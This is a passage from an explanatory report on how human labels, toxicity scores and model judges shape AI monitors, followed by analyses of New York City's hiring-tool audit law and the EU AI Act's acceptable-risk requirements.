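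Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging violations because wrongly finding one may harm a dog's owner, whereas wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it.

The threshold formula from the debate on inductive risk shows how this could work. If a labeller describing a dog considers both errors equally bad, she will call it "large" when she thinks the word is more than 50% likely to fit. If she considers a false accusation twice as bad as a missed violation when she judges the dog, her threshold rises to 2/(2 + 1), or about 67%. She will then describe a dog that she thinks is 60% likely to count as large as "large", but she won't judge it to be a violation. On this account, the labeller makes Rudner's value judgement herself, before any engineer has set a threshold.

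The researchers offer this only as one interpretation. They did not measure how bad people thought each error was, or vary the penalty. If they are right, the gap should be larger when a violation leads to eviction than when it leads to a friendly letter. This would be fairly easy to test.

Mistaken answers may explain part of the gap. Suppose people wrongly answer "yes" to 5% of questions. If they judge a dog that breaks no rule by answering a single question, they will find a violation 5% of the time. If they answer three questions, they will give at least one false "yes" about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), and the formula turns each of these cases into a violation. Such mistakes can't explain why people who knew the rule also marked the individual features less often, but those people may have wanted their reasons to match a verdict they had already given.

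### Models trained on each kind of label

The researchers trained standard image and text models on each kind of label, then tested them on new items, using the verdicts of people who had read the code as the correct answers. For all four codes, the models trained on feature answers were less accurate than the others and more likely to flag items that those people had passed. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

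For comments, using a larger text model still trained on the feature answers improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller model on verdicts instead improved it by 5.5%. Results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, and the difference was not significant in some statistical tests. Even so, checking what its labellers were asked might help a company more than buying a bigger model.

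All of this treats the verdicts as correct, which makes sense if the aim is to reproduce what people would decide, as the researchers assume. But a landlord who meant "no large dogs" literally might say that the people judging violations were too lenient, and that the model trained on descriptions was right. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts before applying the rule, or to reach a verdict and then give the reasons. They point out that American Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the justification. A landlord can learn from the experiment how the two methods differ, but still has to choose between them.

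### What agreement between labellers shows

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing labellers. *Descriptive* instructions invite labellers to give their own views, which is useful for finding out what different people believe. *Prescriptive* instructions ask everyone to apply one written standard, which a company needs if it wants a model to enforce its policy.

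To compare them, the researchers had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in three groups of 20.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they personally felt that the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

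Fleiss' κ (kappa) adjusts for the agreement that people would reach by chance. If A is the observed agreement and E the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The first row implies that chance agreement, E, is about 67%. It is this high when one of the two labels is much more common than the other. People who gave their own views agreed 73.9% of the time, which is only slightly more often than chance would predict. With detailed guidelines, agreement was 78% of the way from chance to perfect.

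The short definition made no improvement. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their personal views, so they were probably relying on their own views too. If an organisation gives its labellers only a sentence or two of guidance, the labels may reflect their opinions rather than its policy.

High agreement shows that labellers are applying a shared standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is good. If a guideline defined every post with a certain swear word as hateful, labellers would agree almost perfectly, but they would also flag people who quote an insult to complain about it. Röttger and colleagues value written guidelines partly because outsiders can read and challenge the belief they contain. They add that even long guidelines have gaps, which labellers must fill with their own judgement.

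Agreement between labellers also doesn't prove that they used the guidelines to choose their labels, just as a matching label doesn't prove that a model followed its policy. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that labellers usually don't record which guideline they applied to each item. Two people may both label a post hateful, one because it threatens a religious group and the other because it is rude.

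The experiment with detailed guidelines also differs from the one with the four codes. Balagopalan's group argue that labellers give descriptions under both of Röttger's kinds of instruction, because even those with the detailed guidelines decide whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech rather than whether it violates a platform's policy. Twenty people might agree almost perfectly on the first question and still become more lenient when asked the second.

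### Toxicity scores and the people behind them

Some monitors have no written standard of violation for labellers to apply. The best-known example is Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for "toxicity". Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score reflects the impact readers would perceive a comment to have. VentureBeat reported that Jigsaw had released a set of training comments, most of them rated by three to ten people. If seven out of ten raters called a comment toxic, a model might learn to predict a 70% chance that a reader would find it toxic.

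Jigsaw built the service for comment sections. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later used it to help evaluate how toxic their AI models' outputs were, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

A score of this kind is descriptive in the sense used for fraud detection, because it predicts how people react. A forum that deletes everything scoring above 80% turns those reactions into a prescriptive rule. The forum chose the threshold, but the raters' reactions largely determine what the rule prohibits, even though nobody asked the raters to write one.

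*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English, the second sentence means the same as the first and isn't an insult.

The researchers traced the problem to human labels. In two widely used collections of tweets, labellers had called tweets in African American English offensive or abusive more often than other tweets. Models trained on these collections added to this disparity. Among tweets that the labellers had not called offensive, one model wrongly labelled 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white speakers.

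They then asked new labellers whether tweets in the dialect could offend anyone. Without further information, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when labellers were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the labellers were white, and some may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the result suggests that part of the bias came from missing facts, which an organisation can supply without changing anybody's values.

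Other differences are harder to remove. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they rated posts with anti-Black content (a correlation of −0.57). People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the same posts as more racist. More traditional people rated swearing as more offensive, though this correlation was weaker (0.25).

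In a pilot study with 571 other posts, the researchers compared Perspective's scores with the ratings of different groups. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other people (0.17). Both correlations are low, and the difference between them narrowly missed the usual level of statistical significance. The result raises the question of whose reactions a toxicity score predicts, but it doesn't prove that Perspective encodes any group's beliefs.

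Google found a similar fault in its own training data. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that the team had audited its raters' labels for accuracy before users discovered that Perspective was wrongly flagging comments that mentioned identities. A second audit traced this to how raters had labelled comments with terms for race, religion and gender. Each label may have accurately recorded a rater's reaction, so checking the labels one at a time would not necessarily reveal the problem.

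These studies describe Perspective as it was several years ago. Jigsaw will close the service after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. Many users will probably switch to language models, whose labels also depend partly on what people have taught them.

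### Disagreement over the safety of AI outputs

Labelling an AI system's answer as safe or unsafe raises the same difficulties. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues had five language models label answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Any two models disagreed on roughly 10% to 20% of the answers. The models were fairly small or old by 2026 standards, and the dataset came without detailed guidelines, so newer models with a precise policy should do better.

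The researchers trace disagreement to labellers' mistakes, ambiguous policies or differences in values, which are much the same causes as those behind the online shop's mismatched labels. A majority vote resolves disagreements in the same way whatever their cause.

To tell them apart, they developed a way to infer each person's unwritten policy. A program first records which features each conversation contains, such as a user asking for advice or a chatbot changing the subject. It then searches for simple rules that reproduce one person's labels, in the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is". Finally, it compares these rules with those that best reproduce safety experts' labels.

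They applied this to 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting the user, which the policy didn't clearly allow or forbid. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

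The last case could be a difference in values or another gap in the policy. Oesterling and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two is blurry, because anyone who clarifies the policy has to decide whether chatbots should correct people. If the developers take the majority's label, they make that decision without noticing, and a model trained on the labels won't learn that some groups objected.

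In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) propose settling as many of these questions as possible in writing and letting language models do the labelling. Their definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long. They gave such definitions to three people and to three language models from different companies, and counted how often each group disagreed on whether someone in a conversation was trying to cause or obtain harm.

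| Category | Split decisions per 1,000 conversations, people | Split decisions per 1,000 conversations, models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The human labellers often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of checking whether it met the definition they were given. They also flagged things that looked harmful but the definition excluded, such as death threats without an identifiable target. Berlin and Swanda think that people can't keep such long documents in mind, so the labellers fall back on intuition.

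Here people were sometimes stricter than the text, whereas those who applied the pet and meal codes were more lenient than the literal rule. These findings are compatible because people seem to have made their own allowances when applying the short codes, which had no exceptions, and they overlooked some of the many exceptions in the long definitions. In both cases, their labels reflected what they considered wrong as well as the written rules.

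Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco AI Defense, which supplies this kind of monitoring to customers, so an independent replication would be useful. Agreement between models also raises the same doubts as agreement between people. Three models may agree because they applied the definition closely or because they learned similar ideas about crime from similar text. Deleting or reversing a clause in the definition, as others have done with models that apply written policies, would help show which explanation is right.

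Comparisons between model judges and people usually report high agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people who checked the same 30 chatbot responses against a written list of violations agreed 88.9% of the time on average, while a person and the model judge agreed 86.7% of the time. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that, on 80 examples, model judges agreed with people about safety at least as well as people agreed with one another.

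Such averages can hide disagreement about the flags. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, people checked a sample of a model judge's decisions. On the safety criteria, they agreed with about 90% of the decisions (91 of 101), confirming 81 of the 84 passes but only 10 of the 17 fails (the flags). The sample is small, and the researchers drew passes and fails separately, so the proportions in ordinary use may differ. An organisation that acts on flags should still check what share of them people confirm, because overall agreement is a poor guide to that share.

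Model judges aren't always stricter than humans. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with clinicians on 50 answers to medical questions. The strictest clinician considered 52% of the answers appropriate and the most lenient 70%. All four judges were more lenient than the strictest clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Adding judges to the panel did not bring it closer to that clinician's standard, and a hospital would first have to decide which clinician's standard it wanted the panel to match.

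### A literal monitor or a trained one

A school that wants a monitor for its meal code therefore faces a dilemma. It can have labellers describe the meals and let a program apply the rule. The verdicts will follow from the recorded features, so anyone can check them, but the monitor will flag meals that most people would pass. Or it can train the monitor on people's verdicts, which should make it more acceptable to the cooks. The monitor will then learn how much doubt those people tolerate and which errors they consider worse, although nobody at the school has approved these standards or written them down.

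Which of these is worse depends on the rule. The school may be glad to have a monitor that is as lenient about peas as its labellers are. But if forum users are lenient about racist comments, some more than others, training on their verdicts could produce a monitor that allows comments the forum's policy is meant to prevent. Recruiting different labellers would change the monitor's standard, so choosing labellers is part of choosing the prescription.

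The school could try to separate the facts from the leniency. Labellers would describe each meal, and the school would announce that a flag requires at least 70% of them to see a forbidden feature. Parents could then dispute how much benefit of the doubt this threshold gives. The threshold should reduce the number of flags, but it may not select the same meals as human judges would. Balagopalan's group found that disagreement about the features did not correspond closely to disagreement about violations, so two meals that both score 70% might get quite different verdicts from people who know the rule.

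The school can also ask the staff for a reason whenever they pass a meal that the literal monitor has flagged. If the cooks keep writing that the children had fruit at morning break, the school can add this exception to the code, and the program can apply it from then on. Berlin and Swanda refine their definitions in a similar way, by turning disagreements between models into explicit rulings that a person reviews. The value judgements are then in the prescription, where people can see them. But the code gets longer, and a parent who wants to know why the monitor flagged her son's lunch may not get through it.

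## New York City's hiring-tool law: a required measurement with no pass mark

New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to measure how a tool treats different groups and to publish the figures, but it does not say which figures are acceptable. The city thus avoided deciding what counts as a violation, a decision a school has to make when it turns its meal code into a monitor.

### What employers must do

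The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. It applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A program that ranks CVs may be covered, but a spam filter or a spreadsheet isn't. The law applies to screening at any stage, not only the final decision, for jobs based at least partly at an office in the city.

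An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

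The law took effect on 1 January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

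The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward, and the impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool puts 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women through to an interview, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.35/0.50 = 0.70 for women. The calculation doesn't account for how well the applicants could do the job, and it is only one of several measures of fairness that generally can't all be satisfied at once.

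The employer must publish the 0.70 but may keep using the tool. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to an audit's results. It adds that employers must still obey anti-discrimination laws, which other bodies enforce.

Those other laws do have a pass mark of sorts. *Disparate impact* means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the New York law, explains the "four-fifths rule" that American regulators and courts have used to look for it. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's, there may be disparate impact. In the example, at least 40 women would have had to get an interview to meet this mark, since 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. This is only a rule of thumb, and a ratio above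 or below 0.8 doesn't by itself prove whether there is disparate impact. Much like a monitor's threshold, it marks the level below which a figure should be investigated.

The city made its calculation consistent with the federal guidelines on employee selection, but left out their 0.8 threshold. In one of the official examples, an employer uses a tool to score 168 applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The city prints this figure in a table without comment.

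That example uses a second version of the ratio, for tools that give scores. It replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. That share may have little to do with who gets the job. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. The auditor may also report this difference, but the rules require only the ratio based on the median.

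### Choices made before the arithmetic

Anyone with the same counts will calculate the same ratio, so the audit is as deductive as a monitor's check can be. But several people have to make decisions before there are any counts.

The city council required auditors to compare groups by sex, race and ethnicity, taking the categories from a federal reporting form. The DCWP then required them to compare combinations of these categories too. In the "culture fit" example, the ratio for all women is 0.82, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for Asian women, which appears only in the combined categories, is 0.33. The council left out age and disability. *Null Compliance* mentions a federal case, settled in 2023, about a system that automatically rejected all older applicants. A New York bias audit could miss a tool like this because the auditor would not have to compare older and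 younger people.

The council wrote the law to cover tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision making. Under the DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Each employer decides whether its own practice meets one of these conditions.

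Suppose a firm gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and references 30%. The score has the most weight, so the law applies. The firm then changes the interview to 40% and references to 20%. The score still counts for 40%, but it no longer outweighs every other criterion, so the firm needs no audit unless it also uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool on the same applicant, and only one has to publish anything.

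The DCWP requires data from the tool's real use, but several employers can pool their data. Suppose the firm with the ratio of 0.70 adds its records to those of other firms that used the same tool and selected 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The combined rates are 50% for men and 48.5% for women, so the firm can publish a ratio of 0.97. The firms can pool their data even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs.

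If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for the test data, so the auditor decides both. Employers may also leave out a region or a period if they say so and explain why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

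Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the DCWP does not allow auditors to guess. Auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation, and the summary gives only their number. If 20 of the 65 rejected women had left the question blank, the records would show 35 of 80 women selected, or about 44%, and the ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.88 even though the tool's decisions had not changed.

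An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense because one person can change a small group's ratio substantially. In another official example, with 2,571 applicants, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. But this is also the only ratio below 0.8 in the table, and an auditor could have used the 2% rule to leave it out. The summary would still have to justify the exclusion and give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

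The city's rules therefore involve many value judgements, even though they set no pass mark. Some of these judgements are public and open to challenge, since the DCWP held hearings on two drafts and changed the rules in response to comments. But an employer usually doesn't disclose its judgement about whether the rules cover its tool.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 to find out what job seekers would see. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

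| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers found no report for about 95% of the employers, but this doesn't show that those employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the report where nobody can find it, or be withholding it. The researchers call this *null compliance* because outsiders can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One firm published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers.

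The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send by email. In a later, broader search, Gerchick et al. (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 16 months after enforcement began. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. This suggests that the small number in the Cornell study was not just due to the students' search method or its timing in the first few months of enforcement, but it can't show how many companies should have published audits.

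Of the 386 published impact ratios in the Cornell study, only nine were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results.

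The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, an average of about 30 each, and one low ratio is enough for a tool to violate the rule. The nine low ratios could all come from one report, or from as many as nine of the 13. The interviews are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because auditors were speaking from memory about their own clients. But they are good evidence that some employers withhold results, which a search of public websites could not establish. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though that employer may have stopped using the tool.

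The 2% rule may have kept some low ratios out of the audits. Auditors left out about a fifth of the ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups. A group that few employers consider will often be too small to appear, so its members have the least information about how the tools treat them.

### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's article *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the DCWP handled complaints and reviewed companies.

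The DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies, they found 17 instances of *potential* non-compliance that the agency had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The gap is too large to be explained by differences in judgment, and it shows that the agency's reviews were unreliable. It doesn't show that half of New York's employers break the law, because 32 companies are a small group and someone would still have to establish how each one used its tool.

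The DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology firm's summary of the audit. Complaining is difficult because the DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool, which applicants can seldom know unless the employer has sent the notice that the law requires. An employer that discloses nothing is therefore the least likely to face a complaint. DLA Piper reports that the city's 311 hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls, so even people who tried to complain could have been sent to the wrong place.

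Enforcement may have improved since. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), says the agency has a larger budget and more staff and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. More inspectors could find more missing audits, but the law would still set no minimum impact ratio for them to enforce.

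### Is it better to leave out the pass mark?

The best argument for the city's design resembles Jeffrey's argument that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide. One published ratio can serve people with different standards. A woman with two job offers may avoid an employer with a ratio of 0.70, whatever a court would think of it. A company choosing between two vendors can compare their figures because the formula is the same for both. A court can consider what the job requires, and might accept a ratio of 0.70 from a tool that tests a skill the work depends on but reject 0.85 from one that tests something irrelevant.

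New York State's law already works this way. The state amended its Human Rights Law in December 2025 to recognise disparate impact expressly, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. An employer can defend a tool that has a disparate impact as job-related and necessary for the business, provided that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. Nobody can tell from an impact ratio whether that defence holds. A fixed limit of 0.8 in the city's law would have been simpler, but it would also have encouraged vendors to stop reducing disparities once their tools scored just above it.

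The audit can be useful even if no outsider reads it. *Null Compliance* argues that the law is most likely to change things by making companies measure their results and discuss whether they need the tool. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

However, this division of labour works only if somebody judges, and the law doesn't require anyone to. Applicants are badly placed to do it. The students often failed to find a report after clicking through 19 pages on average, and none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide. Employers don't have to publish the same figures for their human recruiters, so a woman who sees a ratio of 0.70 for the tool can't know whether the recruiters' ratio would be 0.90 or 0.50.

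Courts can judge only the cases that people bring, and the federal government has largely withdrawn from enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such enforcement a low priority. The state's amendment makes up for some of this, but to use it, an applicant may first need the figures that employers are reluctant to publish.

Although the city's law sets no pass mark, the 0.8 threshold still affects employers' decisions. A company with a ratio of 0.70 knows that publishing it could give someone evidence for a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* calculates that fines for not complying could reach $547,500 a year and argues that lawsuits can cost much more. The age discrimination settlement it cites was for $365,000, so the comparison is less clear than it suggests. But a company that expects the city to overlook it will weigh the cost of a lawsuit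 against an expected fine close to zero, and will probably not publish a bad result. Even if every published ratio is correct, together they make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

The obvious remedy is to set a minimum ratio, which *Null Compliance* suggests, while acknowledging that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. Since January 2026, Illinois has instead treated the use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation if the effect is discriminatory, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Under either approach, somebody has to judge the tool's effect and can be criticised for that judgement.

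*Null Compliance* also proposes two changes that would improve the data without settling what ratio is acceptable. The law could cover every tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight an employer claims to give it, and employers could send their reports to one public collection. These changes should probably come before any minimum ratio. If the city set a minimum while employers still decided whether the law covered them, those with the worst ratios would have one more reason to decide that it didn't.

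## The EU AI Act: who decides what risk is acceptable

New York City's law makes employers publish a figure but does not require any particular result. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lets companies sell an AI system it classes as high-risk only if the system's remaining risk is acceptable. But the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Monitoring software can't test for "acceptable" risk, or for "severely reduced kidney function", until someone chooses a number to define it.

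### Three articles

The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, along with uses in education, employment and policing. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system and uses it is a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures against them. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk left after these measures, both for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges it. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.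 The provider therefore can't wait for the results before deciding what is acceptable, but it can still choose an easy threshold in advance.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to keep monitoring a system after selling it. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, some of it from deployers, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements. The provider must describe how it will do this in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. The data also inform the risk estimates under Article 9. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on the plan, including a template.

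Article 40 offers providers an easier way to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission can ask Europe's standards organisations to write a *harmonised standard*, a technical document that spells out how to meet a legal requirement. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it has a "presumption of conformity". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, authorities presume that the system meets the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. Providers may show compliance in other ways, but few will want the extra work and legal uncertainty. Whoever writes the standard therefore has considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

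### A credit scorer, from the duty to a number

Suppose a company sells banks a program that scores loan applicants. The company identifies several risks, including that the program may lead banks to refuse women more often than men among applicants who would have repaid their loans. The Act requires the company to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, so the company needs a way to measure the risk and a limit on how much of it is acceptable.

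The company prefers to compare wrongful refusals, meaning refusals of applicants who would have repaid. Comparing how many men and women get loans would be easier, but it ignores repayment. Wrongful refusals are hard to count because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the company persuades a bank to give small loans to a random sample of applicants each year, whatever their scores. A year later, 500 men and 500 women in the sample have repaid. The program would have refused 100 of these men (20%) and 125 of these women (25%), a gap of five percentage points.

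The monitor raises a flag if the company has set a limit of three points, but not if the limit is eight. Both results follow deductively from the same data once the limit is set, and Article 9 doesn't specify which limit the company should use.

The sample is also small enough for chance to cause false alarms. Even if the program wrongly refused men and women at the same rate of 20% in the long run, about 11% of such samples would show a gap of more than three points against women. The company could avoid most of these false alarms by raising a flag only when a true gap of three points would have less than a 5% chance of producing a result that large. But the observed gap would then have to reach 7.4 points, and a program with a true gap of five points would go unflagged in about four years out of five. A sample ten times as large would make both false alarms and missed gaps much less likely,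 but the bank would have to lend to many more people who can't repay, which is bad for them as well as for the bank.

The result also depends on the bank, because the program only produces scores and the bank chooses the cut-off below which it refuses a loan. The same program might produce a gap of seven points at a cautious bank and two at a generous one. The company therefore has to assume a cut-off when it tests the program, and then find out from banks which cut-offs they use.

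If the company wanted to compare ethnic groups instead, it would need data that EU law usually restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this permission to deployers when the processing is strictly necessary. A bank can now collect some of the data a fairness check needs, but it still has to decide how large a gap between groups to tolerate.

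For the credit scorer, the work is divided roughly as follows:

| Who | What they supply | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU legislators | The duty to make residual risk acceptable and to test against limits fixed beforehand | None |
| Standards committee (draft standard) | A procedure for setting criteria of acceptable risk | None |
| Provider | The hazard, the measure, the sample and the rule for raising a flag | Three points |
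| Assessor | A check on whether the system meets the requirements | None of its own |

The assessor offers less protection than the word suggests, because Article 43 lets providers of credit-scoring systems do their own assessments. A financial supervisor can investigate later and might object to the three points, but by then the system will have been scoring people for some time.

### What the draft standards require

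The European organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in 2021. Its draft standard on risk management is prEN 18228. According to the scope statement in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, which reproduces part of the May 2026 draft, the standard requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but sets no acceptable levels of risk.

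"Objective" here can hardly mean free of value judgements. Limits of three and eight points are equally objective in that anyone with the data can check whether a system meets them. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, and includes an annex on such evidence for acceptability criteria. Evidence could show that a gap of five points means 40 wrongful refusals a year at a particular bank, but deciding whether 40 is too many requires a value judgement.

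The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". This seems to make the judgement a question of fact, which is how Weber treated reports of what a society values. But society probably has no view on whether the gap in wrongful refusals should be three points or five, because hardly anyone has thought about it. People may also put up with a risk because they don't know about it, so if women have never seen the figures, the company can't infer from their silence what they would accept.

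The definition of risk is another difficulty. The draft combines the probability of harm with its severity, as safety standards usually do, but it counts any interference with fundamental rights as harm, even if the person suffers no other loss. For example, if the credit scorer read applicants' private messages without permission, it would interfere with their privacy even if they all got loans. The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law lets people limit under certain conditions. A company can't weigh an absolute right against the benefits of a better prediction. The draft's separate annex on rights has a section on acceptability criteria for interferences with them.

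A separate draft, prEN 18283, covers fairness. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the German standards institute, describes it as covering concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". The draft may well contain other requirements, but for this kind of bias, the company's own specification determines what counts as a fault. A difference in approval rates is unwanted bias if the company specifies equal rates, but may not be if it specifies only accurate predictions.

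The two draft standards therefore give the company a method for making the value judgement but leave the judgement to the company. This is reasonable for software whose uses the committee can't foresee. But a monitor could check compliance with the company's limit without error, under a plan that fully follows the standard, and never test whether anyone else finds the limit acceptable.

### How much reduction is enough

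Article 9 does restrict the company's choice in one respect. The company can't simply declare a five-point gap acceptable, because Article 9(5) requires it to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Taken literally, this would require any improvement that works, whatever it costs. However, Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, which suggests that costs matter.

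The Commission's original proposal required "any" residual risk to be judged acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* calls this approach unworkable and supports amendments that would bring in reasonableness, costs and benefits, more involvement of the people concerned, and guidance from regulators. The Act's final text refers to the "relevant" residual risk of each hazard.

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable residual risk through proportionality and the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle, which British safety law has used for decades. In its usual form, ALARP requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than its benefit justifies.

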